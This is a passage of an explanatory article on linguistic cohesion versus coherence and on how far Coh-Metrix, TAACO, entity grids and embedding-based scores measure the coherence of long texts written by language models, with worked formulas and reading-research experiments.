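# Cohesion metrics such as Coh-Metrix as measures of coherence in long text written by language models

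## What are cohesion and coherence?

Linguists and reading researchers use the terms cohesion and coherence to describe how the parts of a text connect. Cohesion consists of explicit links in the wording, such as repeated words, pronouns and connectives like *but* or *therefore*. Coherence is the degree to which a reader's mental representation of a text is connected and makes sense. Anyone can count the links in a text, but coherence depends on the reader, so one person can find a page coherent that another can't follow.

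A cohesion metric is a number that a program computes from such links. The best-known program is Coh-Metrix, which Arthur Graesser, Danielle McNamara and colleagues at the University of Memphis presented in 2004 as a tool for analysing reading material. Researchers have since applied it and similar tools to text from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of that text now consists of reports, essays and stories many paragraphs long. Whether a cohesion score indicates how coherent such writing is is partly an empirical question, but the answer depends first on what the two words mean, and linguists were arguing about that long before Coh-Metrix existed.

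### Five kinds of tie

In *Cohesion in English* (1976), the linguists Halliday and Hasan laid the basis for most later work on cohesion. They asked how a listener or reader can tell a unified text from a set of unrelated sentences. Their unit of analysis is the tie, a pair of items in which the reader needs one to interpret the other, or one repeats or echoes the other. They sorted ties into five kinds.

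| Kind of tie | What makes the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A pronoun or similar word stands for something mentioned elsewhere | "Wash and core six cooking apples. Put *them* into a fireproof dish." |
| Substitution | A filler word such as *one* replaces an earlier expression | "Jules has a birthday next month. Elspeth has *one* too." |
| Ellipsis | The speaker drops words that an earlier sentence supplies | "Jules has a birthday next month. Elspeth has too." |
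| Conjunction | A connective marks how two sentences relate | "The frost came early. *So* the growers lost their crop." |
| Lexical cohesion | A word recurs, or a related word appears | "Six *apples* lay in the dish. The *fruit* had begun to brown." |

"Speaker" here covers anyone who produces a text, in speech or in writing. The birthday sentences come from *Discourse Analysis* (1983), where Brown and Yule summarise the scheme and then dispute how much it explains. Substitution and ellipsis differ only slightly, and Halliday later stopped treating them as separate categories. *Ellipsis & Substitution* (2020), a blog post, reproduces a passage in which he and Christian Matthiessen treat substitution as a variant of ellipsis.

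A tie exists only when both of its ends are present. Halliday and Hasan mention a radio comedian who opened an act with "So we pushed him under the other one". The words *so*, *him*, *other* and *one* all depend on something earlier, but nothing precedes the sentence, so it contains no tie. Two sentences can also share several ties. In a recipe that has already mentioned apples, the sentence "Put the apples into a fireproof dish" has two ties to the earlier mention. The word *the* signals that these are the same apples, and the repeated noun makes a separate, lexical tie. Halliday and Hasan add that the repetition would still be cohesive if the writer meant different apples, so a lexical tie can exist between two sentences about different things.

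Conjunction can be additive (*and*, *furthermore*), adversative (*but*, *however*), causal (*so*, *consequently*) or temporal (*then*, *finally*). Brown and Yule point out that *and* can join sentences in any of these relations, and that the relation often holds without a marker. They quote a letter whose writer lists a drink, a meal, coffee at a friend's and bed about midnight. The order of events is clear, although the list contains only one *then*.

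Examples like the letter expose an inconsistency in the original theory. Halliday and Hasan describe cohesion as a relation of meaning and grant that this underlying relation holds a text together, but elsewhere they write as though the visible markers make it a text. Brown and Yule insist on distinguishing the relation from its explicit expression. A program that counts links works from the explicit expression, and cohesion in this narrower sense is what contrasts with coherence.

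### Coherence as something the reader has

The linguists Robert de Beaugrande and Wolfgang Dressler, in their *Introduction to Text Linguistics* (1981), defined coherence as a "continuity of senses". On their account, the concepts in a text and the relations between them must form a continuous configuration. The words on the page prompt that configuration, and the reader has to assemble it. Enkvist (1988) put it more bluntly in *Interpretability, Text Strategies, and Text Types*: "Coherence is a matter of successful processing, not of linguistically specifiable structuring."

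When Graesser, McNamara and colleagues introduced Coh-Metrix in 2004, they also treated cohesion as a characteristic of the text and coherence as a characteristic of the reader's mental representation. They expected cohesion to help readers form a coherent representation, and expected this effect to vary from reader to reader.

A more radical view reverses the usual explanation and holds that cohesion depends on coherence. Morgan (1978), in *Toward a Rational Model of Discourse Comprehension*, asked how readers of the recipe with the six apples know that *them* means the apples and not two of the writer's bachelor uncles, since grammar allows either. Readers choose the apples because they assume that the writer is rational and the recipe coherent. The pronoun therefore can't be what makes the recipe coherent, because readers have to assume coherence to interpret it.

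Morgan's argument is strong for pronouns but much weaker for repeated words, because a reader can notice that *apples* occurs twice without assuming anything about the writer's purposes. Software can detect repetition without understanding a sentence. Repetition is therefore poor evidence that anyone has understood the text, which is the problem with the next example.

### Where the two come apart

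In *Coherence, pseudo-coherence, and non-coherence*, Enkvist (1978) made up a nine-sentence passage that Brown and Yule reprint. In the first sentence, the narrator buys a Ford. The second is about a black car in which President Wilson once rode in Paris. The next four are about the wide discussion of Black English, discussions between presidents that ended last week, the number of days in a week, and the narrator's daily feeding of a cat. The passage ends: "Cats have four legs. The cat is on the mat. Mat has three letters."

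Seven of the eight pairs of neighbouring sentences share a word or a word stem, and the eighth has *Ford* followed by *car*. The passage is about as cohesive as prose can get by a count of links, but it isn't about anything. Brown and Yule suspect that readers still try to connect the first few sentences, hoping that the next one will make sense of the whole.

No one writes like this by accident, and Yule's similar chain in *Discourse analysis*, which gets from a Lincoln convertible to a telephone call, is just as artificial. Such passages show that plentiful ties do not guarantee coherence, but not how often ordinary fluent prose has the same fault. Brown and Yule come somewhat closer to real writing by taking a chase from Arthur Conan Doyle's novel *The Lost World*, leaving its first sentence in place and shuffling the rest. The fugitive now lies motionless before his pursuer has caught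 him, although every pronoun and repeated word is still there. They suggest that a reader who wants to restore the order will mostly work from a picture of the events, with some help from the verbal links.

Conversely, a text can make sense without cohesive ties. *Widdowson's Use of Speech Act Theory in his Approach to Analyzing Discourse*, by Davies, examines an example that the applied linguist Henry Widdowson gave in 1978. One person says "That's the telephone." Another answers "I'm in the bath." The first says "OK." No content word recurs, and the speakers use no connectives. *That* refers to a ringing noise in the house, outside the text, and Halliday and Hasan do not count such reference as cohesion. The exchange is still easy to follow as a request, a refusal with a reason, and an acceptance.

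Widdowson showed this by writing in what the two people left out: a request to answer the phone, "No, I can't answer it because" before the line about the bath, and "I'll answer it" at the end. These additions create ties between the lines, but the exchange already made sense without them.

Written prose also relies on readers to supply connections, even though the reader of a long report has only the page and not the shared house that the telephone exchange depends on. One of Brown and Yule's examples is a letter from a literary agent who reports making one call to a British publisher and continues, "There was immediate interest in *Clear Speech*." Readers connect the interest with the call, although nothing in the wording does.

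### What the reader adds

Readers use what they already know to connect sentences, as another of Enkvist's invented examples shows. In Enkvist's 1988 paper, a goalkeeper writhes on the ground while the ball rolls slowly over a white chalk line and ten thousand fans roar. A whistle sounds just before the players begin to celebrate. The referee declares the kick offside. Enkvist notes that no overt links tie these sentences together, yet the passage is coherent to anyone who knows about football.

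Such a person brings a schema (plural schemata), which is organised prior knowledge that a reader uses to interpret a text. A football schema includes knowing that a ball over the line normally counts as a goal, that referees carry whistles, and that offside cancels the goal. The idea goes back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in 1932. Carrell (1990), in *Reading in a Foreign Language*, describes reading as an interaction between processes based in the text and processes based in the reader, and divides schemata into two types. Content schemata concern the subject, such as football, while formal schemata concern the type of text, so someone who has read many match reports knows roughly what order the next one will follow.

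The schema lets the reader make bridging inferences, which are connections between two statements that the text leaves unstated. Here the reader infers that the referee blew the whistle, that the whistle concerned the ball that had just crossed the line, and that the celebration was premature. Each inference closes a cohesion gap, a point where the text has no explicit link.

The result is a situation model, the reader's representation of what the text describes, built from the text and prior knowledge. In this case it contains a disallowed goal, although the words "disallowed goal" appear nowhere in the passage. Enkvist called this representation a "text world" and considered a piece of discourse interpretable if people can build a world around it in which it makes sense.

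Brown and Yule give a reason to think that readers keep such a model and do not simply follow the chain of words back. In a recipe they made up, the cook kills "an active, plump chicken", prepares it for the oven, cuts it into four and roasts it. Each *it* traces back to the words *an active, plump chicken*, but nobody imagines an active chicken going into the oven, because readers update their model of the chicken at each step.

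A reader's knowledge can determine which ties they see. Brown and Yule quote the opening of William Faulkner's *The Sound and the Fury*, in which a narrator watches people hitting something near a flag and a table. A reader sees *hitting*, *flag* and *table* as related words only if they realise that the people are playing golf.

### Why count links, and what would justify it

Ties are neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence, but evaluators count them mainly because it costs much less than paying readers. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two language models on 500 prompts, and each model writes a 5,000-word report for every prompt. At 250 words a minute, each report takes twenty minutes to read. Having three people read each report would take 1,000 hours, and the evaluator would have to pay for those hours again after the next change to either model. A program can count ties in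 the same thousand reports for almost no money, gives the same numbers on every run, and needs no reference answer for comparison.

Cohesive ties arguably also carry some information about coherence. Tierney and Mosenthal (1981), in *The Cohesion Concept's Relationship to the Coherence of Text*, quote the linguists Jerry Morgan and Manfred Sellner on a biography of Churchill. A coherent biography will mention Churchill often, so *Churchill*, *he* and *his* will recur. Morgan and Sellner warned against treating this recurrence as the cause of coherence, since it is an effect of coherent content. But an effect can sometimes be used to measure its cause, and how well that works here depends on what else produces the recurrence.

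Psychologists who design tests call this construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is named after. The "construct" is that quality, which nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or coherence. A score can fail by covering too little of the quality, which is called construct underrepresentation. A spelling test would be a poor measure of writing ability for this reason, and a count of repeated words has the same defect if it cannot detect when events are in an impossible order. A score can also fail because something other than the quality affects it, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a mathematics test with difficult wording partly measures reading.

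Tierney and Mosenthal tested whether counts of cohesive ties could measure coherence, and found that topic strongly affected some of the counts. Twelve students in their last year of school wrote essays from prepared outlines, one on Nathaniel Hawthorne's life and one on the theme of evil in his fiction. The researchers coded the ties by Halliday and Hasan's scheme, and three teachers of college rhetoric ranked the essays on each topic for coherence. Topic alone accounted for 86 per cent of the variance in one measure, the share of all ties that were pronouns or lexical ties referring to Hawthorne. The kinds of conjunctive ties also differed by topic. In the biographies, 67 per cent were expressions such as "as a child" or "after college", while in the essays on evil, 75 per cent placed the reader in one of the stories or novels.

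Within each topic, the researchers found no relation between the pattern of ties and the teachers' rankings. They concluded that cohesion has no direct causal relationship to coherence. The following year, *Cohesion Is Not Coherence* (Carrell, 1982) criticised the use of cohesion as a measure of coherence. Twelve writers are too few to support the researchers' conclusion, since a sample that small could easily hide a moderate correlation. The study also compared the proportions of different kinds of tie, not how densely each text was linked. The effect of topic is much harder to dismiss. If an evaluator had one model write biographies and another write thematic essays, the ties in their texts could differ greatly even if both models wrote equally coherently.

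## What do Coh-Metrix and similar tools compute?

In Tierney and Mosenthal's study, people read each essay and coded its ties. Coh-Metrix automates a narrower version of that work. It finds repeated words, connectives and a few other features of the wording, and computes rates and averages from them that researchers can compare between texts.

Coh-Metrix grew out of reading research. In *Coh-metrix*, Graesser, McNamara and Kulikowich (2011) trace the program to the finding that cohesion helps most readers with most texts, but knowledgeable readers sometimes make more inferences when a text is less cohesive. Researchers studying this needed an objective way to check how cohesive their experimental texts were.

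The program first splits the text into paragraphs, sentences and words. It labels each word's part of speech from the surrounding syntax, because *bank* can be a noun (a river bank) or a verb (to bank on something). It reduces words to a base form, so that *table* matches *tables*. WordNet, a large lexicon annotated by experts, provides further labels, such as which verbs describe one thing causing another. The program then calculates the cohesion scores from these results with simple arithmetic.

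### The overlap matrix

Suppose a text has *n* sentences. The program compares every sentence with every other and stores the answers in a matrix *R*, where *R*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if sentences *i* and *j* share a noun or a word stem, and 0 if they don't. Local overlap is the share of neighbouring pairs that have a 1:

$$\text{local overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} R(i,\,i+1)}{n-1}$$

Global overlap is the share of all pairs that have a 1:

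$$\text{global overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} R(i,\,j)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The 2004 paper that introduced Coh-Metrix has an appendix with a four-sentence matrix, in which the linked pairs are 1–2, 2–4 and 1–4. The following invented sentences have the same pattern:

1. The river flooded the town in March.
2. Engineers had inspected the levee along the river a month earlier.
3. They had found nothing wrong.
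4. The town has since raised the levee by two metres.

| | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 1 (*river*) | 0 | 1 (*town*) |
| Sentence 2 | | 0 | 1 (*levee*) |
| Sentence 3 | | | 0 |

Only one of the three neighbouring pairs, 1–2, has a link, so local overlap is 1/3. Three of the six possible pairs have links, so global overlap is 1/2.

An index that matches nouns counts no link between sentence 3 and any other sentence, although *they* plainly means the engineers. Halliday and Hasan would count that pronoun as a tie, and a reader needs it to follow the passage. Coh-Metrix has a version of the index, called argument overlap, that includes pronouns, but it matches a pronoun only with the same pronoun, so *he* in one sentence and *he* in the next count as a link even if they refer to two different men.

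Graesser and colleagues describe three other versions of overlap. Noun overlap requires two sentences to share a noun. Stem overlap is looser because a noun in one sentence can match a word of any class with the same stem in the other, as *photograph* matches *photographed*. Both are yes-or-no measures for each pair of sentences, while content word overlap is a proportion of words, so a pair with four content words in common can score higher than a pair with one.

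The yes-or-no versions depend on where the sentences end. If a semicolon after *earlier* joins sentences 2 and 3 of the flood passage, every pair of the three resulting sentences shares a noun. Local overlap then rises from 1/3 to 1, and global overlap from 1/2 to 1. *The impact of differences in text segmentation on the automated quantitative evaluation of song-lyrics* (2020) raises the same concern about lyrics, noting that many of the measures in Coh-Metrix 3.0 rely on the sentence as their basic unit. In any kind of text, longer sentences contain more nouns and so have more chances to match, which means that a language model that writes longer sentences than another can score higher for that reason alone.

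Some researchers use a window between the local and global extremes. *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* (2025) compares each sentence with up to *w* sentences before it, with *w* running from one to four:

$$\text{windowed cohesion} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\;\sum_{j=1}^{\min(w,\,i-1)} \text{sim}(s_i,\,s_{i-j})$$

Here sim is either a measure of shared referents or a similarity between vectors. If sim is 1 for a shared noun and 0 otherwise, a window of one gives local overlap, which is 1/3 for the flood passage. A window of two gives 2/3 and a window of three gives 1. The sum grows with the window while the denominator stays the same, so scores can be compared only if they are computed with the same window.

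### Connectives and causal verbs

Connectives need no matrix. The program counts them and divides by the length of the text, to give an incidence per 1,000 words:

$$\text{incidence} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{number of connectives}}{\text{number of words}}$$

Coh-Metrix counts connectives per 1,000 words, so a 1,200-word essay with 18 connectives scores 15. It reports separate rates for additive, adversative, causal and temporal connectives, a division similar to Halliday and Hasan's, and for a fifth class of logical connectives (*therefore*, *if*).

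A raw rate of connectives does not account for how many connections a text needs. An account of a bridge collapse, for example, may need more causal connectives than a description of a garden. Coh-Metrix therefore has a second index, causal cohesion, that compares causal particles (words such as *because* that mark a causal link) with causal verbs (verbs that describe events and changes of state).

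$$\text{causal cohesion} = \frac{\text{causal particles}}{\text{causal verbs} + 1}$$

A passage with four causal particles and seven causal verbs scores 4/(7 + 1), or 0.5. Adding one to the verb count prevents division by zero, but it can skew the scores of short passages. Two uses of *because* in a passage with no causal verbs give a score of 2, four times as high. With raw counts, the score also rises slightly with length. Two particles and three verbs give 0.5, while twenty particles and thirty verbs, in a text ten times as long, give 0.65.

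Coh-Metrix applies the same idea to goals, using particles such as *in order to*, and to time. For time, it also measures how consistently a text keeps to one tense and aspect. The flood passage shifts from *flooded* to *had inspected* and then to *has raised*, which lowers its consistency. Phrases like *a month earlier* signal such shifts, and Graesser and colleagues take a low ratio of signals to shifts to indicate poor temporal cohesion.

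The program's output lists these indices under the heading "Situation Model". Georgia State University's *Coh-Metrix Advanced Overview* explains the heading as the level of mental representation beyond the obvious words, such as the plot of a narrative. A ratio of *because* to causal verbs measures less than that heading suggests. The program analyzes only the wording that might help a reader build such a model, and it can't check whether a *because* introduces a real cause.

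### Latent semantic analysis and "world knowledge"

Overlap counts miss any link between different words. Enkvist's football passage repeats hardly any words, so it would score close to zero. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) can detect some of these links. It counts how often each word occurs in each document of a large corpus, then condenses the table of counts with singular value decomposition to give each word a vector of 100 to 500 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so *hammer* is close to *screwdriver*.

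The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

In a space with only two dimensions, *hammer* might be (4, 3), *screwdriver* (3, 4) and *orchid* (−3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The cosine for *hammer* and *screwdriver* is (12 + 12)/25, or 0.96, and for *hammer* and *orchid* it is (−12 + 12)/25, or 0.

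To compare two sentences, the program combines the word vectors in each sentence and takes the cosine between the two combined vectors. It averages these cosines over pairs of neighbouring sentences for a local score and over all pairs for a global one. Another index estimates how much of each sentence's information the earlier text already gives. If *G* is the given information and *N* the new, the score is *G*/(*N* + *G*), which runs from 0 for an entirely new sentence to 1 for one that adds nothing new.

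The 2004 paper described Coh-Metrix as sensitive to world knowledge, and in 2011 Graesser and colleagues described LSA as a way to represent "word and world knowledge". This description has some merit, because LSA can learn associations that a text doesn't state. The football passage never says that whistles go with referees, but LSA can learn this from its corpus, much as people learn it from watching matches.

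But the association is an average over a corpus, so the score depends only on the text and the corpus, not on the reader. A longtime football fan and someone who has never seen a match may disagree about whether Enkvist's passage makes sense, but the cosine for each pair of sentences is the same for both. At most, the score approximates what a typical reader of the corpus would find familiar.

Association covers only part of what even that typical reader knows. *Offside* and *goal* occur in similar documents, so their vectors will be close, but the vectors do not encode the rule that offside cancels a goal.

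The developers of Coh-Metrix originally planned to account for differences between readers. According to the Transliteracies Project, an online-reading research project based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the grant proposal had users setting "the amount of background knowledge in the reader" and the reader's language skills. Version 2.0 had no such setting. The *Coh-Metrix* grant summary from the Institute of Education Sciences, the US funder, describes the team's experiments on how the effects of cohesion varied with prior knowledge, reading ability and motivation, in third- to fifth-grade children and in undergraduates. An evaluator could partly carry out the original plan by building one LSA space from children's books and another from medical journals. That would distinguish two groups of readers, but not individuals within a group.

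### Later versions and the easability scores

The number of Coh-Metrix indices has varied. The 2004 paper reported over 200, and the Transliteracies Project counted 60 in version 2.0. McNamara, Graesser and colleagues (2014), who describe version 3.0 in *Coh-Metrix Measures*, report that public versions have offered between 40 and 80 indices, while internal versions have 600 to 1,000, many redundant or unvalidated. *From Spin to Swindle*, which used the program to look for falsification in financial text, counts 110 in the standard output.

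A researcher who tests all 110 indices at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect five or six to show a statistically significant difference between two sets of texts even when there is no real difference. *From Spin to Swindle* used a selection algorithm to cut the 110 to 29, but indices chosen because they separate one set of texts well may not separate the next.

Graesser and colleagues condensed the indices into a few "easability" scores for teachers, who don't want a hundred numbers. They ran 53 measures on 37,520 texts of the kind American pupils encounter from kindergarten through high school, then applied principal component analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single weighted sum. Eight components accounted for 67.3 per cent of the variation among the texts, and five of them became the main profile.

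| Component | What raises the score | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrativity | Familiar words, pronouns, verbs of action | 18.5% |
| Referential cohesion | Words and ideas that recur across sentences | 14.1% |
| Syntactic simplicity | Short sentences with familiar structure | 9.5% |
| Word concreteness | Words that evoke mental images | 6.3% |
| Deep cohesion | Causal and intentional connectives | 5.5% |

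The 2011 paper calls the last of these "causal cohesion", which was later renamed "deep cohesion". The remaining three components, on verbs, logic and time, are still in version 3.0. McNamara, Graesser and colleagues' *Coh-Metrix Measures of Text Readability and Easability* (2014), a chapter of the same book, lists all eight.

Despite its name, deep cohesion is a weighted sum of measures like those in the previous sections, mostly of connectives and particles. It might still track deeper understanding if writers tend to use *because* where readers need it, but testing that would require experiments with readers.

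A component score is the number of standard deviations a text lies above or below the average of the texts that the developers analysed. A percentile expresses that score as a rank. On a normal curve, a score of 1 is at about the 84th percentile. The developers' texts averaged 289 words. A percentile probably means little for a report of 5,000 words, because the developers didn't build the scale from texts of that length.

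Genre affects the scale too. Science texts in the collection had much higher referential cohesion than language arts or social studies texts. Graesser and colleagues suggest that science writers repeat terms to help readers unfamiliar with the subject. The reason may instead be that terms such as *mitochondrion* have no good synonyms. Either way, a model that writes about cell biology will tend to score higher on referential cohesion than one that writes about a family quarrel, much as topic affected the ties in Tierney and Mosenthal's essays. The 2014 book has separate norms for the three genres and for different grade levels, which helps if the text being measured belongs to one of them.

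Studies that use these indices sometimes rename or redefine them. *Linguistic complexity of EFL writing with different levels of English proficiency* (2026), a study of 66 student compositions, groups fourteen Coh-Metrix variables, including pronoun counts and overlap between neighbouring sentences, as "local coherence", and four more, including overlap across all sentences, as "overall coherence". *Writing creativity, cohesion, and formal linguistic competence in LLMs* (2026) keeps the word *cohesion* but defines deep cohesion as the proportion of conjunctions, especially causal ones. This is a simpler quantity than the Coh-Metrix component score of the same name, so results for one may not hold for the other.

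### Getting a long report into the program

Coh-Metrix 3.0 was already the current version in 2020, and the 2026 study of student compositions still used it. As of September 2026, people could request the desktop program through a form on the *Coh-Metrix* page of SoLET Lab, a research group at Arizona State University. The lab also offers a free web tool, the Text Ease and Readability Assessor (T.E.R.A.), which it describes as taking a "short passage" and returning percentiles on the five main components.

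Georgia State University's *What is the Coh-Metrix?* gives an input limit of fewer than 1,000 words. SoLET Lab's page lists no limit for the desktop program, so evaluators with access to it may not face one. Those who do must split a long report into parts, which affects the two kinds of overlap very differently.

A 5,000-word report with twenty words to a sentence has 250 sentences, which form 249 neighbouring pairs and 31,125 pairs in all. The evaluator has to split it into at least six parts to stay under the limit. Six parts separate only five neighbouring pairs, so local overlap barely changes. But if the parts are nearly equal, about 26,000 of all the pairs have their two sentences in different parts, and the program never compares them. It then computes "global" overlap as an average over the remaining 16 per cent of pairs, whose sentences lie fairly close together.

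The formula for global overlap covers every pair of sentences in a text, but the 2011 paper describes the all-pairs indices as comparing sentences within a paragraph. The difference hardly mattered for school passages of 289 words. In a long report, though, a within-paragraph average does not measure whether the conclusion relates to the introduction.

### TAACO and overlap between paragraphs

Scott Crossley and colleagues released TAACO, the Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Cohesion, in 2016. It runs on the user's own computer and processes whole folders of files, which suits large collections of reports. Many of its indices resemble those in Coh-Metrix. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025), a study of paper abstracts from before and after the launch of ChatGPT, uses TAACO to measure word overlap between sentences, the LSA cosine between neighbouring sentences, and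 the proportion of several kinds of connective.

TAACO's main addition for long text is word overlap between paragraphs. Coh-Metrix 3.0 compares paragraphs by LSA, but its word-matching indices work on sentences. If a text has *m* paragraphs, a paragraph score has the general form

$$\text{paragraph overlap} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \text{sim}(P_k,\,P_{k+1})$$

where sim compares the words of one paragraph with those of the next. A yes-or-no comparison is nearly useless here, because two neighbouring paragraphs of a hundred words on any related subject will almost always share at least one content word, and the score will sit close to 1. Indices that measure how many words recur are more informative. They do need some adjustment for length, since long paragraphs have more words to share.

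Paragraph overlap suits the way writers organise long texts better than sentence overlap does. The first sentence of a new paragraph may share no noun with the sentence before it but still return to the previous paragraph's main subject. Sentence overlap would record a gap there, while paragraph overlap might not. But paragraph overlap still compares only adjacent paragraphs, so a report that drifts slowly from one subject to another over forty paragraphs can score well on every comparison.

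TAACO finds connectives from word lists, which can be rough. The lists for the abstracts study include *for*, *and* and *nor* as basic connectives, and *after* and *again* as temporal ones. But *for* is usually a preposition, as in "a grant for the town", so a program that matches the word without checking its role will count connectives that aren't there. *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* notes that connectives are so varied that detecting them requires sophisticated software.

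### Entity grids and sentence embeddings

Both programs treat a repeated noun as a link regardless of what the noun is doing in the sentence. The entity grid, which Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata described in full in 2008, takes grammar into account. It has a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing mentioned. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of the sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. For the main entities in the flood passage, the grid is:

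| Sentence | River | Town | Engineers | Levee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – |
| 2 | X | – | S | O |
| 3 | – | – | S | – |
| 4 | – | S | – | O |

The engineers column has an S in sentence 3 because the software matched *they* to the engineers. Each column gives a series of transitions between neighbouring sentences, such as S to S for the engineers between sentences 2 and 3. Four symbols allow sixteen possible transitions. Barzilay and Lapata's program calculates how common each one is in a text. It is trained on examples, such as news articles and shuffled copies of them, to learn which mixture of transitions tends to go with the original order. The method is based on the idea that coherent texts usually stay with an entity for a while and keep it in a prominent role.

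That version needs training data. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, adapt the grid into a fixed formula and apply it to short stories by people and language models. If *E<sub>j</sub>* is the set of entities in sentence *j*, and the text has *n* sentences, their score is

$$C_{\text{entity}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{|E_j\cup E_{j+1}|}\sum_{e\,\in\,E_j\cap E_{j+1}}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{same role}]\right)$$

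The bracket is 1 if the entity has the same role in both sentences and 0 otherwise. Each entity that appears in both sentences therefore adds 1 point, or 1.5 if its role is the same, and the program divides the total by the number of different entities in the two sentences. The highest possible score is 1.5.

In the flood passage, the river carries over from sentence 1 to sentence 2 in a new role, which gives 1 point divided by 4 entities, or 0.25. The engineers carry over to sentence 3 and remain the subject, which gives 1.5 divided by 3, or 0.5. Nothing carries over to sentence 4, which gives 0. The average of the three values is 0.25. If the software fails to connect *they* with the engineers, the middle value drops to 0 and the average falls to 0.08. The score therefore depends heavily on how well separate software resolves pronouns.

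A more recent alternative drops entities altogether and compares sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network assigns to whole sentences. The formula is the average cosine of neighbours:

$$C_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\,\mathbf{e}_{i+1})$$

This measure is local overlap with each pair of adjacent sentences scored by a cosine instead of a 0 or 1. Many embedding networks take word order and context into account, whereas LSA adds up the same word vectors in any order. The average still rises with similarity whether or not the similarity makes the text more coherent, and a text that repeats one sentence throughout gets the maximum score of 1.

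Marco and colleagues also have a score for longer range. They cut a story into *M* equal sections and use a topic model, a program that finds clusters of words that tend to occur together, to give each section a vector **t** of topic proportions. They then average the cosine over every pair of sections:

$$C_{\text{global}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{t}_i,\,\mathbf{t}_j)$$

Comparing every pair of sections would detect a slow drift in topic that comparing only neighbouring sections would miss, because it includes comparing the first section with the last. It would also give a lower score to a report that was meant to cover several subjects.

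Marco and colleagues' results show how much the choice of formula matters. One of their datasets has twelve stories from *The New Yorker* and twelve from each of three older language models. They list the first two scores below as "entity coherence" and "local coherence".

| Writer | Entity score | Embedding score | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.121 | 0.306 | 16.2 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.063 | 0.353 | 16.4 |
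| GPT-3.5 | 0.048 | 0.414 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0.049 | 0.356 | 21.9 |

The human stories are at least about twice as coherent as the models' stories by the entity score, but the least coherent of the four sets by the embedding score. The same reversal appears in a second dataset of film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and by GPT-4. Pron has the higher entity score (0.084 against 0.038) and the lower embedding score (0.324 against 0.476). Sentence length can't explain the whole reversal, since the human, Claude and GPT-3.5 stories in the first dataset have sentences of almost the same length. The models' sentences may stay close in subject and mood without following the same characters from one to the next, though differences in how the software handles pronouns could produce part of the gap.

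## Why does a text hold together for one reader and not for another?

Cohesion metrics such as Coh-Metrix give a text the same score whoever reads it. Between the 1930s and the 1980s, psychologists and reading researchers ran experiments that kept the wording fixed and varied what readers knew. The results show how much a text's coherence depends on that knowledge.

The series begins with Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). Bartlett gave English readers "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story in which a young man joins a war party, decides that his companions are ghosts and dies the next morning. The readers wrote the story out from memory after fifteen minutes and again after longer delays. They changed canoes to boats and seal hunting to fishing, and often left out the ghosts. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from their own schemata and seldom reproduce it literally.

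Bartlett's analyses were informal, and for a long time his result looked doubtful. In *Frameworks for Comprehending Discourse* (1976), Anderson, Reynolds and colleagues report that later researchers had mostly failed to find such gross errors, and that one psychologist thought the evidence strong enough to reject Bartlett's theory. They suggest this was because most of the later experimenters had used passages whose author, readers and scorers shared the same schemata, and readers have little reason to distort a text that already fits what they know. In *Can Bartlett's Repeated Reproduction Experiments Be Replicated?* (1999), Bergman and Roediger report that they used Bartlett's own story and did find the distortions.

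If Anderson and colleagues are right, readers should disagree about whether a text holds together mainly when it assumes knowledge that only some of them have.

### One passage, with and without its title

In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson tested people who presumably all had the relevant knowledge, and varied whether they could use it. They played 52 people a recorded passage about washing clothes that called the task a "procedure" and never used the words "washing" or "clothes". In the passage, you arrange things into groups, though one pile may be enough. You may have to go somewhere else if you lack facilities, and it is better to do too few things at once than too many.

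According to InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a page for psychology students, some listeners learned the topic of the recorded passage before hearing it, some learned it afterwards and some never learned it. They all rated how well they had understood the passage, then wrote down what they could remember. Two judges scored each answer against a list of 18 ideas.

| When listeners learned the topic | Listeners | Comprehension (1 to 7) | Ideas recalled (of 18) |
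|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 2.29 | 2.82 |
| After the passage | 17 | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| Before the passage | 18 | 4.50 | 5.83 |

Knowing the topic in advance roughly doubled both figures. Learning it afterwards didn't help, although these listeners knew as much about laundry as the others. The distinction Spiro (1980) draws in *Schema Theory and Reading Comprehension* between having a schema and using it explains this result. A reader who learns on page nine of a report what the first eight pages were about is in a similar position, but can turn back, which Bransford and Johnson's listeners couldn't do.

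In the twelve sentences of the passage that InThinking prints, no noun recurs from one sentence to the next, so local noun overlap is 0 out of 11. An evaluator who took this as a sign of incoherence would have been right about two of the three groups. Counting the title as an opening sentence leaves overlap at zero, now 0 out of 12, because the passage contains neither *washing* nor *clothes*, even though those two words doubled recall.

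Bransford and Johnson made their passage about washing clothes vague on purpose, whereas a writer would normally mention the clothes. The size of the effect they found is therefore a poor guide to how much knowing the topic helps readers of ordinary prose.

### Two stories in the same words

Listeners without the title knew that they didn't understand the text. Anderson and colleagues (1977) showed that readers can also interpret the same text differently without noticing that another interpretation is possible.

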